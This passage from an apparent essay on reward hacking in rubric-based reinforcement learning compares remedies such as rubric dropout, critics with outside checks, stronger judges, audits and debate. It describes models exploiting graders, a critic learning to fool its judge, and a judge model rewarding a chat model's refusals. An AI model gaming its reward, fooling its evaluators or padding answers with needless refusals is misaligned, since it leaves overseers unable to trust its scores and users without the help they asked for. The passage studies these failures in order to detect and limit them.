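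*Rubric Dropout* can be read as a test of auditing, and its results strongly favor auditing. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped training at the peak would have had a science model that scored 67.5, while half dropout averaged only 57.4 late in training. Regular checks by the stronger model would have helped more than dropout, provided that its scores were right and the developer acted on them. Dropout is still useful when better grading is too expensive or nobody knows when to stop.

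The auditor must be independent, which is hard to guarantee if the auditor is another language model, as shown when GPT-4.1 rated the chat model's refusals highly. Human auditors make different mistakes, but they can also miss a well-hidden trick.

### What each remedy needs

The best choice depends mostly on what a developer already has:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
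| Opposing critic | A balanced contest and a judge that can follow it | Slower training; the critic may mislead the judge |
| Critic with an outside check | A reliable way to check each alleged error | Errors that nothing can check go unpunished |
| Rubric dropout | Many criteria, none of them essential | Slows hacking without stopping it |
| Program as an anchor | A checker for at least part of the task | A small weight changes little |
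| More capable judge | A stronger model that is affordable to run | The rubric may still omit something important |
| Retraining the judge | Fresh, correct labels | Repeated human work |
| Audit | Better evidence for a sample | Finds hacking after it has begun |

For a coding agent, the outside check is probably the easiest assumption to meet, since the environment can run the code that the critic complains about. Training an agent to write research reports allows fewer such checks and may require human labels or a stronger judge, although stronger judges didn't end the exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as a judge, and debate is meant for that situation.

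Developers can't easily predict whether a debate will be balanced, but they can partly monitor the balance without labels. If the critic starts winning almost every time on tasks that the agent used to complete, it has probably learned to fool the judge. A steady win rate is less informative, because the agent and the critic could be getting better at fooling the judge at the same pace.
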